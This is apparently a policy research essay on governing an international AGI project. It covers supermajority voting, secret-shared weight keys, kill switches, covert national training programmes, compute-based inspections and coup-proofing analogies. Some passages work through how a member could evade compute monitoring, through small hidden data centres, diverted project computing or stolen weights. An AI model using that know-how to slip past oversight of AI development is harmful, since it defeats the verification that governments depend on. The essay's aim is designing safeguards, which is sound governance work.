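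The last row of the table applies if countries in good standing hold equity without votes. The draft doesn't make clear whether they do. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, but a country can be in good standing without being a member. Either way, few of these countries would sit on the board of governors, because a seat requires more than 1 percent of the investment. Even New Zealand, a founder, might not get a seat if the eight smaller founders split their 15 percent in proportion to the size of their economies.

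The treaty could instead require two thirds of all equity, including shares without votes. The United States would then always need 14.7 points from other governments. But if companies held 23 percent, the other governments would have only 25 points, and any group of them with slightly more than ten could block a major decision.

The founders' condition is a simpler safeguard because it does not depend on who buys shares. The United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders to agree to any proposal. With the error rates used above, and independent votes, they would agree to 99 percent of sound American proposals and 6 percent of unsound ones. The draft treaty ought to include the condition because it would block most unsound proposals and very few sound ones.

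A supermajority rule also protects members who benefit from inaction. The draft makes enforcement of the agreement a major decision, and the members other than the United States together hold at most 48 percent of the votes, so they could never punish it without its consent. Neither of Forethought's lists of major decisions includes approving large training runs outside the project. If a simple majority is enough to approve one, the United States could authorise its own national run. The founders could close both gaps by barring members from voting on their own conduct or requests.

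### Shared keys and kill switches

A shared key enforces a voting rule mathematically. The usual method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the secret is the number 7. The person who sets up the scheme chooses a random line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives three people the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the secret, but one person cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For nine founders and a threshold of six, the scheme uses a fifth-degree polynomial, which takes six points to determine. Real systems use arithmetic on remainders so that five points reveal nothing about the secret.

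Under such a rule, four founders could block decryption of the weights by refusing to take part, and a thief would have to steal six shares. The rule would also work when some founders are absent. If each founder has a 90 percent chance of responding when the project needs the key, at least six will respond 99 percent of the time.

A shared key gives less protection while a model is in use. Computers normally have to decrypt the weights to train or run a model, and whoever controls the building might then copy them. Special chips could keep the decrypted weights out of reach, but they would have to withstand tampering by the host government. A shared key is therefore best suited to finished models in storage. For a model in daily use, the chips could be designed to stop working unless at least six founders renewed permission each month.

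Kill switches pose the opposite danger, because any one holder may be able to stop everything. If each of nine holders has a 2 percent chance of using the switch wrongly in a given month, the chance of a wrongful stop that month is 17 percent (1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 0.17). The chance of at least one in a year is 89 percent. If two holders had to act together, the chance would fall to 1.3 percent a month and about 15 percent a year. Under monthly renewal, a wrongful stop would take four refusals at once, which has about a 1 in 50,000 chance of happening in a given month.

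The 2 percent figure is invented, and again the mistakes would not be independent. A false report that Washington had seized a data centre would alarm all eight other founders at once, so a rule requiring two holders to agree would do little to prevent the stop.

Forethought leaves open whether one founder could use the switches alone. How much that matters depends on what the switch does. A paused training run can restart from its last saved copy, but destroyed chips might take a year to replace. One good arrangement would let any founder pause the computers for three days, after which they would restart unless a second founder objected. If nine founders each had a 2 percent chance of pausing the computers by mistake in a given month, the project would lose about half a day a month on average. Lukas Finnveden has suggested a variant that Washington might find easier to accept, in which each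 founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own.

### How Intelsat divided its decisions

Under the original Intelsat's permanent agreement, which JAXA, the Japanese space agency, reproduces, a governor's vote depended on how much the member or members he represented used the satellites for public telecommunications. A country whose traffic grew faster than everyone else's gained votes. Forethought would instead fix the American share at 52 percent, however much the other members later contributed.

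Intelsat also kept daily business away from its members. Under its interim arrangements, a committee of members authorised the American company Comsat to allot satellite capacity to users on the organisation's behalf. The committee's chairman, rather than Comsat, signed a set of three-year contracts worth $25 million connected with NASA's communications network, according to *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969).

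Changing the organisation's constitution took much longer. Governments concluded the permanent agreement in August 1971, and it came into force in February 1973. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1971) required approval from two thirds of the states in the interim arrangement, with a further condition on what those states held. This is close to the double test in Forethought's main text. The delay of almost eighteen months did little harm because the interim arrangement stayed in force. An AGI project could likewise tolerate slow constitutional votes if its old rules remained workable in the meantime.

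We can't tell from these rules how often the United States got its way, but a later dispute suggests that it did not always need to win a vote. Shortly before Intelsat was privatized, the US Congress considered a bill that the board thought might violate American obligations. SpaceNews reported that the board moved to call an emergency meeting of all 143 member nations and convene an arbitration tribunal, and that the United States could have been expelled if it was found in breach and did nothing about it. Expulsion would be a weak threat against a country with half of an AGI project's computers on its soil.

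### Britain's veto over the atomic bomb

The closest precedent for a veto over a dangerous technology is the Quebec Agreement, which Roosevelt and Churchill signed in August 1943. Each country promised not to use atomic weapons against anyone else "without each other's consent". The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), keeps this promise separate from how the project was run. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian was to agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. The text gave neither country a veto over particular experiments.

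The consent clause did not slow the project. Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, describes how Field Marshal Wilson, Britain's military representative on the committee, told London on 30 April 1945 that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July, and Wilson delivered it to the committee on 4 July (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, 1945, item 3). That was twelve days before the first test explosion and about a month before Hiroshima. The approval covered any use against Japan, so the Americans did not have to ask again before Nagasaki.

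It is much less clear whether Britain could have refused. The British official historians thought the British government knew its opinion hardly mattered. Other historians think Churchill wanted the bomb for his own reasons, mainly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans objects that both accounts treat Britain as a single decision-maker. Three of the men closest to Churchill on atomic matters had reservations about how the Americans would use the bomb. One of them, the ambassador Lord Halifax, went to the American Secretary of War on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan at least 48 hours' warning. But Churchill would not let the cabinet or the chiefs of staff be fully informed. When an adviser asked him to tell more people, he wrote "What can they do about it?" in the margin.

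A veto that one leader holds in secret checks a foreign government only if that leader is willing to use it. For an AGI project, each founder could require a second approval at home, perhaps from a committee of its legislature, before it voted or used its share of the key. This resembles the committees of subcommittees that Sah and Stiglitz discuss. If the second body had the same error rates as the first, each founder would approve 81 percent of sound proposals and 9 percent of unsound ones. A six-of-nine rule would still pass 93 percent of the sound proposals and almost none of the unsound ones. A unanimity rule would pass only 15 percent of the sound ones.

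Britain's veto lasted less than four and a half years. According to a memorandum attached to *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950), Senators Vandenberg and Hickenlooper were very disturbed by the veto and pressed for its removal. Arneson recounts in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* that earlier attempts to replace the whole agreement had failed, partly because the two countries disagreed about how much technical information the Americans owed Britain. Britain wanted that information for its own atomic programme.

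In January 1948, Britain agreed to drop the consent clause. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told a congressional committee that the two sides had done this informally, in the minutes of a meeting, which did not need the Senate's approval. He said the clause appeared to require consultation, but its text required consent, a stronger duty. Britain also gave up most of its uranium stockpile, although its negotiators had arrived with orders to ship none of it.

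Almost three years later, Truman told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting Britain. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman said no. American officials then asked the British to delete the promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with the Americans but kept it in their own files.

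The Quebec clause is weak evidence that a veto restrains a stronger partner, because Britain never refused its consent. It is better evidence that such a veto can be bargained away, since Britain needed things that the United States controlled and gave up the veto in a wider deal. A shared key would be harder to ignore than a promise, because the Americans could not decrypt the weights without key shares held by other founders. But a founder that depended on the project for computing or military protection could still be pressed to hand over its share. Requiring all nine founders to approve any change to the key arrangement would help, because Washington would then have to win over every one of them.

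### Where the delay would arise

Sah and Stiglitz distinguish between committees, whose members decide at the same time, and hierarchies, whose members decide one after another. Committees cause the least delay and hierarchies the most, and delay does more harm when a competitor might get there first, as in a patent race. Suppose each government takes a week on average to reply, and its chance of replying on any given day doesn't depend on how long it has already taken. Nine governments in sequence would take nine weeks on average. If all nine received the request together, the sixth reply would arrive after about one week on average and the last after 2.8 weeks, so most of the wait under unanimity would be for the three slowest governments.

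Discussion adds more time. If each government needs an hour to explain its position, nine governments need nine hours at a joint meeting but 72 hours if they talk only in pairs.

A project can tolerate a week's wait for approval only if the decision is rare. If researchers had to stop work and wait a week for approval 50 times a year, they would spend almost the whole year waiting. They might also become as passive as Diem's officers. The decision to release a model's weights, however, might come up once a year or never. The founders could consider it while testers were still working, so the vote would add little or no delay.

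Forethought's plan mostly gets this right. Companies would do the development, and the American majority would settle ordinary questions. Its rule on the values trained into models covers only fundamental matters, such as a ban on loyalty to one country, so engineers could correct everyday faults without a vote. Choosing a contractor needs a supermajority, which could cause a long delay at the start while members argued for their own companies, but the project would seldom have to choose again.

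Deployment is the hardest case because the plan does not distinguish between selling a model to the public and letting the project's own researchers use it. If AI systems do much of the research, an older model has to do the work while a new one waits for approval. But internal use also gives a small group its first chance to turn a powerful model to its own ends. The founders could approve routine research uses in advance and require a new vote when a model gains a specified dangerous ability or when someone wants to use it for military planning. Each approval should also expire after a few months. Otherwise, consent to one model could become consent to all its successors, just as Britain's consent to the first bomb also covered the second.

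## Whether members would start covert national programmes

A government that has to wait for its partners' approval, or expects them to refuse, may start building its own AI. If the joint agreement forbids this, the government would have to do so in secret. Rulers who have weakened their armies by coup-proofing have a similar problem, and some look for another means of defence.

### How rulers make up for a weakened army

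*Recouping after Coup-Proofing* (Brown, Fariss and McMahon, 2016) argues that a ruler who has coup-proofed wants protection that does not give his officers more power. It studies two substitutes for a stronger conventional army: alliances, and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Saddam Hussein, for example, feared that a bigger conventional army would endanger him at home, so he used chemical weapons against Iran to support the army he had.

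Their data cover countries worldwide from 1970 to 2001. They measured coup-proofing by the effective number of military organisations and by whether an ethnic minority ruled the country, since such regimes often fill the officer corps with members of their own group. The results supported the argument for both substitutes. In one comparison, their model gave a minority regime a 98.4 percent chance of possessing nuclear weapons, against 42.6 percent for an otherwise similar regime. These figures cannot be typical, because only about nine states had nuclear weapons in those years. One was South Africa under white minority rule, so the estimate may depend heavily on a single country.

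The weapons data are a bigger problem. They come from a list compiled by Michael Horowitz and Neil Narang. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that governments hide such programmes, but they expect the list mainly to miss real ones, which would make a link with coup-proofing harder to find. In *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, Poor Toulabi (2021) argues that the list instead includes too many. It has 33 states pursuing chemical weapons between 1945 and 2000, and he thinks the true number is considerably lower. He blames vague definitions and unverified American allegations, which later publications repeated until they looked like established fact. For instance, inspectors who went to Libya after 2003 learned that its long-suspected biological weapons programme had never existed. If accusers were quicker to suspect coup-proofed dictatorships, such errors could make coup-proofing seem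 linked to weapons programmes even if it isn't.

Poor Toulabi's work suggests another explanation for the results on coup-proofing, though he did not retest them. He found that domestic unrest helped lead some regimes to acquire chemical or biological weapons. A ruler's fear of his own people might lead him both to divide his army and to acquire such weapons, without either causing the other. Brown and colleagues note that causation could also run the other way in the result on alliances, since a ruler with a powerful patron can divide his army at less risk.

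McMahon, one of the joint article's three authors, has also qualified its starting point. *Protecting the State* (McMahon 2015) argues that a ruler can trust politically reliable officers with more power because they are less likely to turn on him. If so, ethnic favouritism might do less harm to an army than the joint article assumes, and a minority regime would have less weakness to make up for.

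The idea that a government looks for a substitute when it cannot rely on its main instrument is plausible, but the statistics are therefore only modest evidence for it. Sudduth points out that substitutes let rulers protect themselves without relaxing their coup-proofing. Similarly, founders with their own secret programmes would have less reason to fix bad rules in the joint project.

### What differs when partners impose the checks

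Saddam could loosen his own checks when Iran became more dangerous. A member of a joint project could not remove a check that its partners wanted to keep, so it might have a stronger reason than Saddam had to seek an alternative, such as a covert national programme. But the check would also protect the member from its partners, so it would have less to fear from relying on the project.

A member would also have open, lawful alternatives to a covert programme. Under Forethought's draft treaty, it could freely train models using fewer than 10²⁷ operations. It could train larger ones with approval if it let inspectors verify that the models would not learn to automate much AI research. It could also train engineers, build data centres and form a voting bloc, the nearest counterpart to an alliance.

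Forethought recommends that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. It suggests they might threaten to build a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", or might buy as many chips as they could and promise to use them only in an international project. Such a stockpile would be a legal bargaining tool, but if negotiations failed it would also give its owner a head start on a secret programme.

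Governments would probably try the lawful options first because they carry no penalty. They might turn to covert work if those options seemed too slow, and members could easily disagree about what counts as too slow. McMahon's thesis includes a model, written with Branislav Slantchev, in which the danger of an army becoming disloyal arises when it and the ruler disagree about how strong a foreign enemy is, not simply when the enemy is strong. Similarly, a member that believed a rival was six months behind the joint project would object to delays that seemed sensible to a member that believed the rival was three years behind. The founders could reduce this disagreement with little effort by sharing their intelligence about rivals.

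A covert programme would also create a danger at home. The joint project's checks would not cover it, and a minister or general might end up controlling a powerful system that few of his colleagues knew about.

### Why Britain built its own bomb

Britain's decision to build an atomic bomb is the best-known case of a partner in a joint weapons project starting its own programme. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that their countries would keep working together after the war. But the McMahon Act, which became law in August 1946, made it a crime to share atomic secrets with any foreign country. Most of the members of Congress who voted for it had never heard of the Quebec Agreement, which was still secret.

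In January 1947, a special committee of Prime Minister Attlee and five other ministers decided to develop a British atomic bomb. Attlee left out the two economic ministers who had objected to the cost of an earlier atomic plan, and he did not tell the full cabinet. Parliament learned of the decision in May 1948, from a brief answer to a member's question. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

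The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told the committee that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly", which supports the view that exclusion caused the decision. But Attlee's government had approved a reactor to make plutonium in December 1945, a month after President Truman had promised full cooperation and eight months before the McMahon Act. Britain evidently wanted the means to make a bomb even when it still had some hope of American help. It was used to being a great power and had no guarantee that American troops would defend Europe, since NATO did not yet exist.

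Checks on the wartime project do not seem to have played any part in Britain's decision to build its own bomb. In January 1947 Britain still had its veto over American use of the bomb, but the veto did not give it any bombs or the knowledge to make them. If exclusion had any effect, it probably made the decision firmer and the programme more expensive, because British scientists had to rediscover things their wartime colleagues already knew.

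In 1949 the two governments discussed a merger in which the Americans would make bombs for both countries. The talks collapsed after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in their programme, for passing secrets to the Soviet Union. We therefore can't tell whether guaranteed access would have persuaded Britain to end its own programme.

The British programme was secret from the British public, but it did not break a promise to the United States, and American officials knew that Britain was building reactors. A founder that secretly trained a large model would be breaking a treaty, so it would have more to lose than Britain did.

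Britain's nuclear programme also brought it diplomatic benefits. After Britain tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957, the US Congress changed the law, and the two countries resumed nuclear cooperation in 1958. If a joint AGI project offered better terms to any member that revealed a successful secret programme, it would give the other members a reason to start one.

### When a hidden programme would be worthwhile

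A member's choice can be written as a simple inequality. It should start a covert programme if

*p* × *V* > *C* + *d* × *P*

where *p* is the chance that the programme proves decisive, *V* is what that would be worth, *C* is the cost, *d* is the chance of detection and *P* is the penalty. A programme is decisive only if the joint project fails the member and the member's own work succeeds in time. The joint project could fail it because a partner seizes the project, or because other members block access to a model it needs.

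Suppose a decisive programme is worth 1,000 points, costs 30 points and has a 20 percent chance of succeeding in time. The penalty if it is detected is 60 points, and the chance of detection is 50 percent, roughly what a 20 percent chance each year adds up to over three years. The right-hand side is then 30 + 0.5 × 60 = 60 points. The table shows how the left-hand side might change with the voting rule. All the figures are invented.

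| Voting rule | Chance a partner seizes the project | Chance others block access | *p* | *p* × *V* | Start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest member decides alone | 20% | 5% | 5% | 50 | No |
| Every founder has a veto | 5% | 35% | 8% | 80 | Yes |
| Six of nine founders must agree | 8% | 7% | 3% | 30 | No |

Giving every founder a veto makes a seizure much less likely, but in this example it makes access so uncertain that a covert programme becomes worthwhile. The six-of-nine rule prevents nearly as many seizures with far fewer refusals. With other numbers, universal vetoes could also discourage covert work. The left-hand side depends only on whether a rule reduces the chance of seizure by more than it increases the chance of refusal.

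Giving every founder a veto protects each of them against a seizure, but it also creates the risk that one founder will refuse another access to a model. Members could reduce that risk by agreeing that any model the project deploys must be available to all founders on the same terms. A founder could then block a dangerous model for everyone, but could not withhold a useful one from a single partner.

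The United States might be the most likely member to cheat because it would have the best chance of succeeding. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance of building a decisive system in time and no fear that a partner will seize the project. Under the six-of-nine rule, *p* would be 7 percent of 70 percent, or 4.9 percent, and the programme would be worth 49 points. If the United States can also block its own punishment, as the draft treaty allows, the programme only has to be worth more than its cost of 30 points, so the United States should start it. Barring members from voting on their own conduct would bring the right-hand side back to 60 points, which is more than the programme would be worth.

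False accusations weaken deterrence too. If an innocent member has a probability *f* of suffering the penalty anyway, the condition becomes

*p* × *V* > *C* + (*d* − *f*) × *P*

because staying honest no longer guarantees safety. If *f* is 20 percent, the right-hand side falls from 60 to 48. Even in the table's first row, where the largest member decides alone, a covert programme would become slightly worthwhile. False accusations are a real possibility, since Iraq had ended its unconventional weapons programmes about a decade before the United States invaded to remove them.

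Governments do not make such decisions by calculation alone, and pride would push some members towards a national programme even if the joint project gave them everything they needed. Attlee's ministers talked about Britain's standing in the world, which is hard to put on either side of the inequality.

### A training limit that weakens each year

The draft treaty would detect covert programmes mainly by their size, but AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of roughly five to fourteen months.

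If the number of operations needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, a model that took 10²⁷ operations would take about a ninth as many two years later. The next table shows what this would mean for someone trying to hide a 100-day training run. It assumes chips similar to Nvidia's H100, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and drawing 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment.

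| Years after the limit is set | Operations for the same capability | Chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 15 megawatts |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 5 megawatts |

A site drawing 400 megawatts is hard to hide, but a 5-megawatt data centre is an ordinary commercial building. Newer chips would do the same work with fewer machines and less power.

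The treaty lets the project change the limit as algorithms improve. The project could divide the limit by three each year, but it would then have to find much smaller sites, and the limit would cover more ordinary work. After four years the limit would be about 10²⁵ operations, which is below most outside estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. The draft does not list changes to the limit among its major decisions, so the United States could apparently set it alone. Other members might suspect the United States of lowering the limit to hold back their companies.

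The limit might weaken more slowly than the table suggests, for two reasons. A covert team would need to know the better methods, and the joint project might keep many of them secret. The team would also be reproducing a capability that the project had reached years earlier, which might no longer be decisive. But if the first model could greatly speed up AI research, a copy made two years later might still allow a member to start its own intelligence explosion.

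A member could also avoid a large training run by stealing the project's model weights. It would then need computers only to adapt and run the model. A training limit offers little protection against this, so securing the weights matters for preventing covert programmes by members as well as theft by outsiders.

Greater efficiency lowers both terms on the right-hand side of the inequality. Suppose it cuts the cost of a covert programme from 30 points to 10 and the chance of detection from 50 percent to 10 percent. The right-hand side then falls to 16, and a covert programme becomes worthwhile under every voting rule in the first table, including six of nine. A good voting rule would therefore not deter covert programmes for long unless small ones also became easier to detect.

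### Whether contributions would use up the means to cheat

If members put most of their money, chips and engineers into the joint project, they would have less left for a secret one. This is a reasonable argument against expecting covert programmes, at least for the first few years. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. If the founders paid for such a run in proportion to their equity, the eight smaller ones would pay $150 billion between them, or about $19 billion each on average. A secret run that reached the same capability two years later would cost about $110 billion, nearly six times that average, and few of these governments could hide spending on that scale.

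Two years after that, the same capability would cost about $12 billion, less than the average member had already contributed. Money would then be a weak constraint, at least for Japan or Germany. Chips and people would probably constrain a government for longer, because they are scarcer and it could not get more of them simply by borrowing.

The draft treaty does not treat chips consistently. Forethought hopes that suppliers will agree to sell the most advanced chips only to the project, but the draft gives members the right to buy frontier chips. If members can own large numbers of them, inspectors have to find out what each data centre is doing, which is much harder than finding out whether it exists. Members might also divert some of the project's own computing. If the eight smaller founders equally shared the half of it located outside the United States, each would host about 6 percent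 of the total. But project staff from other countries would work at those sites and could notice missing capacity, whereas outsiders might never enter a national data centre.

### What inspectors could find

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues explain why governments can monitor computing more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, usually in one place with a large supply of electricity, and a few companies dominate their production. They suggest an international register of AI chips and ways to monitor the chips' use without revealing private information. But they warn that better algorithms and hardware could weaken such controls, and that controls give people a reason to evade them.

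Brown and Friedman argue that nuclear arms control has worked fairly well largely because nuclear programmes need several warehouse-sized facilities, thousands of scientists and engineers, and special machinery that countries usually have to import. They contrast this with a base for cyber warfare, which can look like a student dormitory. At 10²⁷ operations, a covert AI programme would resemble the nuclear case. A smaller programme would be easier to hide, but not as easy as a group of hackers, because it would still need a few thousand unusual chips.

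Several proposed founders already have national programmes that could hide a covert one. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in September 2025, has about 24,000 suitable chips. On the assumptions above, two years after a 10²⁷-operation model was trained, JUPITER could reproduce it in about four and a half months. Britain's Isambard-AI, with about 5,400 chips, would need nearly 20 months at that point, but only about two months after another two years. In October 2025 Nvidia announced that South Korea's government and companies would install more than 260,000 of its chips.

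None of this suggests that these governments plan to break a future agreement. Many scientists use JUPITER and Isambard-AI and would notice if either became unavailable for months. The South Korean chips were for several owners, who would have to cooperate to combine them. A covert programme would be easier to hide in a new military data centre, since officials could refuse to say what the centre was for.

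Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), identified six largely independent ways to check what large groups of chips are doing, including security features inside the chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and whistleblower programmes. If each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation and they were fully independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 88 percent. But Baker and colleagues cautioned that many of the technologies did not yet exist or had not been seriously tested, so a project that started soon would have to rely mostly on information from people, power records and chip sales.

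People may be the most useful of these for detecting small programmes. A country's best AI researchers know one another and would wonder why a dozen of their colleagues had left for unnamed government jobs. The joint project would employ many of these researchers and could protect anyone who reported a secret programme in their own country.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent. Poor Toulabi compared combinations of conditions under which states ended their chemical weapons programmes and found that, in some cases, joining the convention was enough by itself to explain why they did. Its members accept inspections while keeping large chemical industries, much as members of an AI agreement would keep their data centres. But many states may have found chemical weapons easy to give up because they offered little military advantage. An AGI that could determine which country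 dominated the world would be far harder to give up.

Inspections would also need to be backed by a penalty that gives an offender a reason to stop. The draft treaty would exclude countries that lose their good standing from all AI-related trade. That might deter a government that has not yet started, but one that had already been excluded would have no reason to shut its programme down. Like Britain after 1946, it would have lost access to the joint work and would have a strong reason to finish its own. It would be better to first suspend the member's right to buy chips and require inspections, then restore its privileges if it dismantled the programme.

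## Whether faster rivals would overtake a checked project

Inspections and penalties might deter a member from starting a covert programme, but they would not bind a country outside the agreement. Such a rival could build AGI without votes, shared keys or split sites, and might finish first. A ruler with a strong foreign enemy seems to have the same problem, since the measures that protect him from his army make him easier to defeat. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) argues that the problem is milder than most scholars thought, because a strong enemy also gives the army a reason to stay loyal.

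### Why a strong enemy can keep a general loyal

According to the usual argument, a stronger enemy calls for a stronger army, which is better able to overthrow the ruler. McMahon and Slantchev think this overlooks that a general who takes power still has to fight the enemy, and gets nothing if he loses.

In their model, a ruler first chooses a general and decides how much money and equipment to give him. The general then either attempts a coup or stays loyal. Finally, whoever holds power faces the enemy. The army's strength, *S*, is the general's competence multiplied by his resources. The ruler's own guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1). The army beats an enemy of strength *E* with probability *S*/(*S* + *E*). Ruling is worth 1 to the general, his position under the present ruler is worth *b*, and attempting a coup costs him *c*. His choice is between

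value of loyalty = *b* × *S*/(*S* + *E*)

value of a coup = *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *E*) − *c*

A stronger enemy reduces what he can expect from either choice, because he may not survive to enjoy it. But a tempting coup has more to lose, and its cost stays the same. The general therefore remains loyal if

*E* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − *b* − *c*]

McMahon and Slantchev illustrate the model with *b* at 0.25, *c* at 0.30, and enemies of strength 1 and 4. With those values, an army of strength 4 gives these results:

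| Enemy's strength | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | General's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | Coup |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.10 | Loyalty |

The general has an 80 percent chance of overthrowing the ruler in both rows. He doesn't attempt a coup in the second because he would have only a 50 percent chance of keeping power, compared with 80 percent in the first.

In this model, a ruler who knows the enemy's strength can always avoid a coup, but sometimes only by weakening the army. Allowing for what an army costs, the best one against the strong enemy has a strength of 4, and the general would stay loyal with anything up to about 4.5. Against the weak enemy the best strength would be 3, but he would rebel with more than about 2.2. The ruler therefore keeps the army at 2.2, which lowers her chance of victory from 75 to 69 percent. So the rulers who have to weaken their armies are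 those with moderate enemies. McMahon and Slantchev give the example of Gaddafi, who faced only moderate foreign threats for most of his 42 years in power. Even with the best army, though, a ruler has only a 50 percent chance of surviving a strong enemy.

The danger of a coup returns if the general knows how strong the enemy is and the ruler does not. If the ruler prepares for a strong enemy and it turns out to be weak, the general may stage a coup, as in the first row of the table. If she prepares for a weak enemy, he stays loyal, but his army will be too small if the enemy turns out to be strong.

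McMahon and Slantchev also doubt that rulers deliberately choose weak generals. A ruler pays for resources but not for competence, so she does better to appoint the ablest general and give him less. They tested this on Iraq's high command. If Saddam Hussein had tolerated able generals only while Iran threatened him, he should have removed them once the war ended. Of the 27 people other than Saddam who held posts in the high command in 1987 or 1988, eleven still had the same job by 1990 or 1991 and eight had been promoted. The fate of four was unknown, but even if Saddam had purged all four, he would have kept 76 percent of those still alive.

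This is weak evidence that he did not restore his other controls. Commanders can keep their posts while losing the freedom to train their units or talk to one another, and such restrictions were central to Talmadge's account of Iraq. The follow-up period was also short, and Iraq was at war again by early 1991.

### Coups in wartime

Several statistical studies support the claim that an enemy makes coups less likely. In *When War Helps Civil–military Relations*, Talmadge and Piplani (2016) found that the risk of a coup falls during long interstate conflicts, and found no sign that war raises it. In *External threats and political survival*, Arbatli and Arbatli found that between 1960 and 2000, a country in a militarised confrontation with another state was about 60 percent less likely to experience a coup attempt.

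Powell found that leaders at greater risk of a coup start more disputes. This counts against the possible objection that countries in foreign conflicts were safer to begin with because rulers who fear a coup avoid such conflicts. It would also make the protective effect of conflict harder to see. It is less clear why conflict has this effect. Talmadge and Piplani argue that war closes off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups. McMahon and Slantchev suggest instead that rulers and officers learn from war how strong the enemy is, so they disagree less about it.

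Kim (2018), in *International Conflict, International Security Environment, and Military Coups*, found that wars and militarised conflicts lowered the risk of a coup, but that a chronically threatening environment raised it. An AI race that lasts for years without fighting looks more like the chronic threat. McMahon and Slantchev's model could also explain this difference, because in peacetime officers and rulers have little hard evidence about the enemy and more room to disagree.

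The kind of enemy may also matter. In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) writes that officers can be disloyal without staging a coup, by not defending the ruler against a rebellion. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it may have little reason to fight for the old one. Paine argues that such an army is loyal only when it faces a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime's elite.

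### Whether an AI race would protect a joint project

A founder that seized the project would still have to beat its rival, and it would probably lose its partners' money, staff and computers. If that loss halved its strength after the seizure, the advantage of a coup in McMahon and Slantchev's example would fall from 0.14 to about 0.03 against a weak enemy and would be negative against the strong one. A project that depends on several countries therefore gives its strongest member a reason to keep to the agreement while the race is close.

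The mechanism behind Talmadge and Piplani's result would carry over less well, because a war can send potential plotters to the front, whereas an AI race would keep them in the laboratory with the most powerful models. Paine's argument raises a different problem. The companies hired to train the project's models might expect to keep their contracts under whoever won, so they would have less to fear from a seizure than the governments would.

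The protection would also end when the project needed it most. McMahon and Slantchev warn that a ruler who has built a strong army could be in grave danger if the enemy suddenly disappeared. In the table, a general who faces no enemy gets 0.25 from loyalty and 0.50 from a coup. An AGI project might aim for a lead so large that its rivals no longer mattered. If it succeeded, its strongest member would have no outside reason for restraint.

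A close race would also be a convenient reason to drop the checks, much as Saddam loosened his controls when Iran was winning. The American government and the project's managers would probably have the best information about the rival's progress, and looser rules would also give them the most freedom. If they exaggerated the rival's strength, the other founders might give too much power to a partner that faces little outside threat, which is the mistake that leads to coups in the model. So although a race should somewhat reduce the temptation to seize the project for a time, it is a poor reason to remove the checks.

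### How much delay a lead can absorb

Suppose a project would take *T* months to build AGI without checks, and its nearest rival would take *T* + *L* months. If checks lengthen the work by a fraction *f*, the project stays ahead only if

*T* × (1 + *f*) < *T* + *L*, or *f* < *L*/*T*

If *T* is 18 and *L* is 6, the limit is 33 percent. If pooling the members' resources makes the work a quarter faster, the unchecked work takes 14.4 months, and checks can lengthen it by up to 67 percent before the rival catches up at 24 months. More generally, if pooling multiplies the speed of the work by *s*, the limit is *s*(1 + *L*/*T*) − 1. The next table keeps *T* at 18 months. These figures and the other examples based on them are illustrative.

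| Lead before checks or pooling | Limit if bureaucracy slows work by a tenth | Limit at the original speed | Limit if pooling speeds work by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10% | 22% | 53% |
| 6 months | 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 7 months | 25% | 39% | 74% |

Three checks that each lengthen the same work by a tenth together lengthen it by 33.1 percent, which would use up nearly all of a six-month lead on a project of about 18 months. A check that doubles the time for only a twentieth of the work adds just 5 percent. Longer projects have a lower limit because the same six-month lead is a smaller share of their length, so a three-year project could be lengthened by only 17 percent before rivals caught up.

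Pooling would have to save a lot of time to make the project a quarter faster. If a shortage of computing accounted for 40 percent of the project's time, and pooling doubled the number of computers, the total time would fall by a fifth, which amounts to working a quarter faster. If the shortage accounted for only 20 percent of the time, the same doubling would speed up the work by about 11 percent.

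Finishing just ahead of the rival would also leave no time for caution. Forethought thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time during an intelligence explosion could be hugely valuable. If the project set aside three months for pauses, checks could lengthen the rest of the work by up to 17 percent without pooling, or 46 percent with it, and the project would still finish ahead of the rival.

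### How far ahead the leading developers are

A six-month lead is close to recent estimates of the gap between the best models and those behind them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the gap on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

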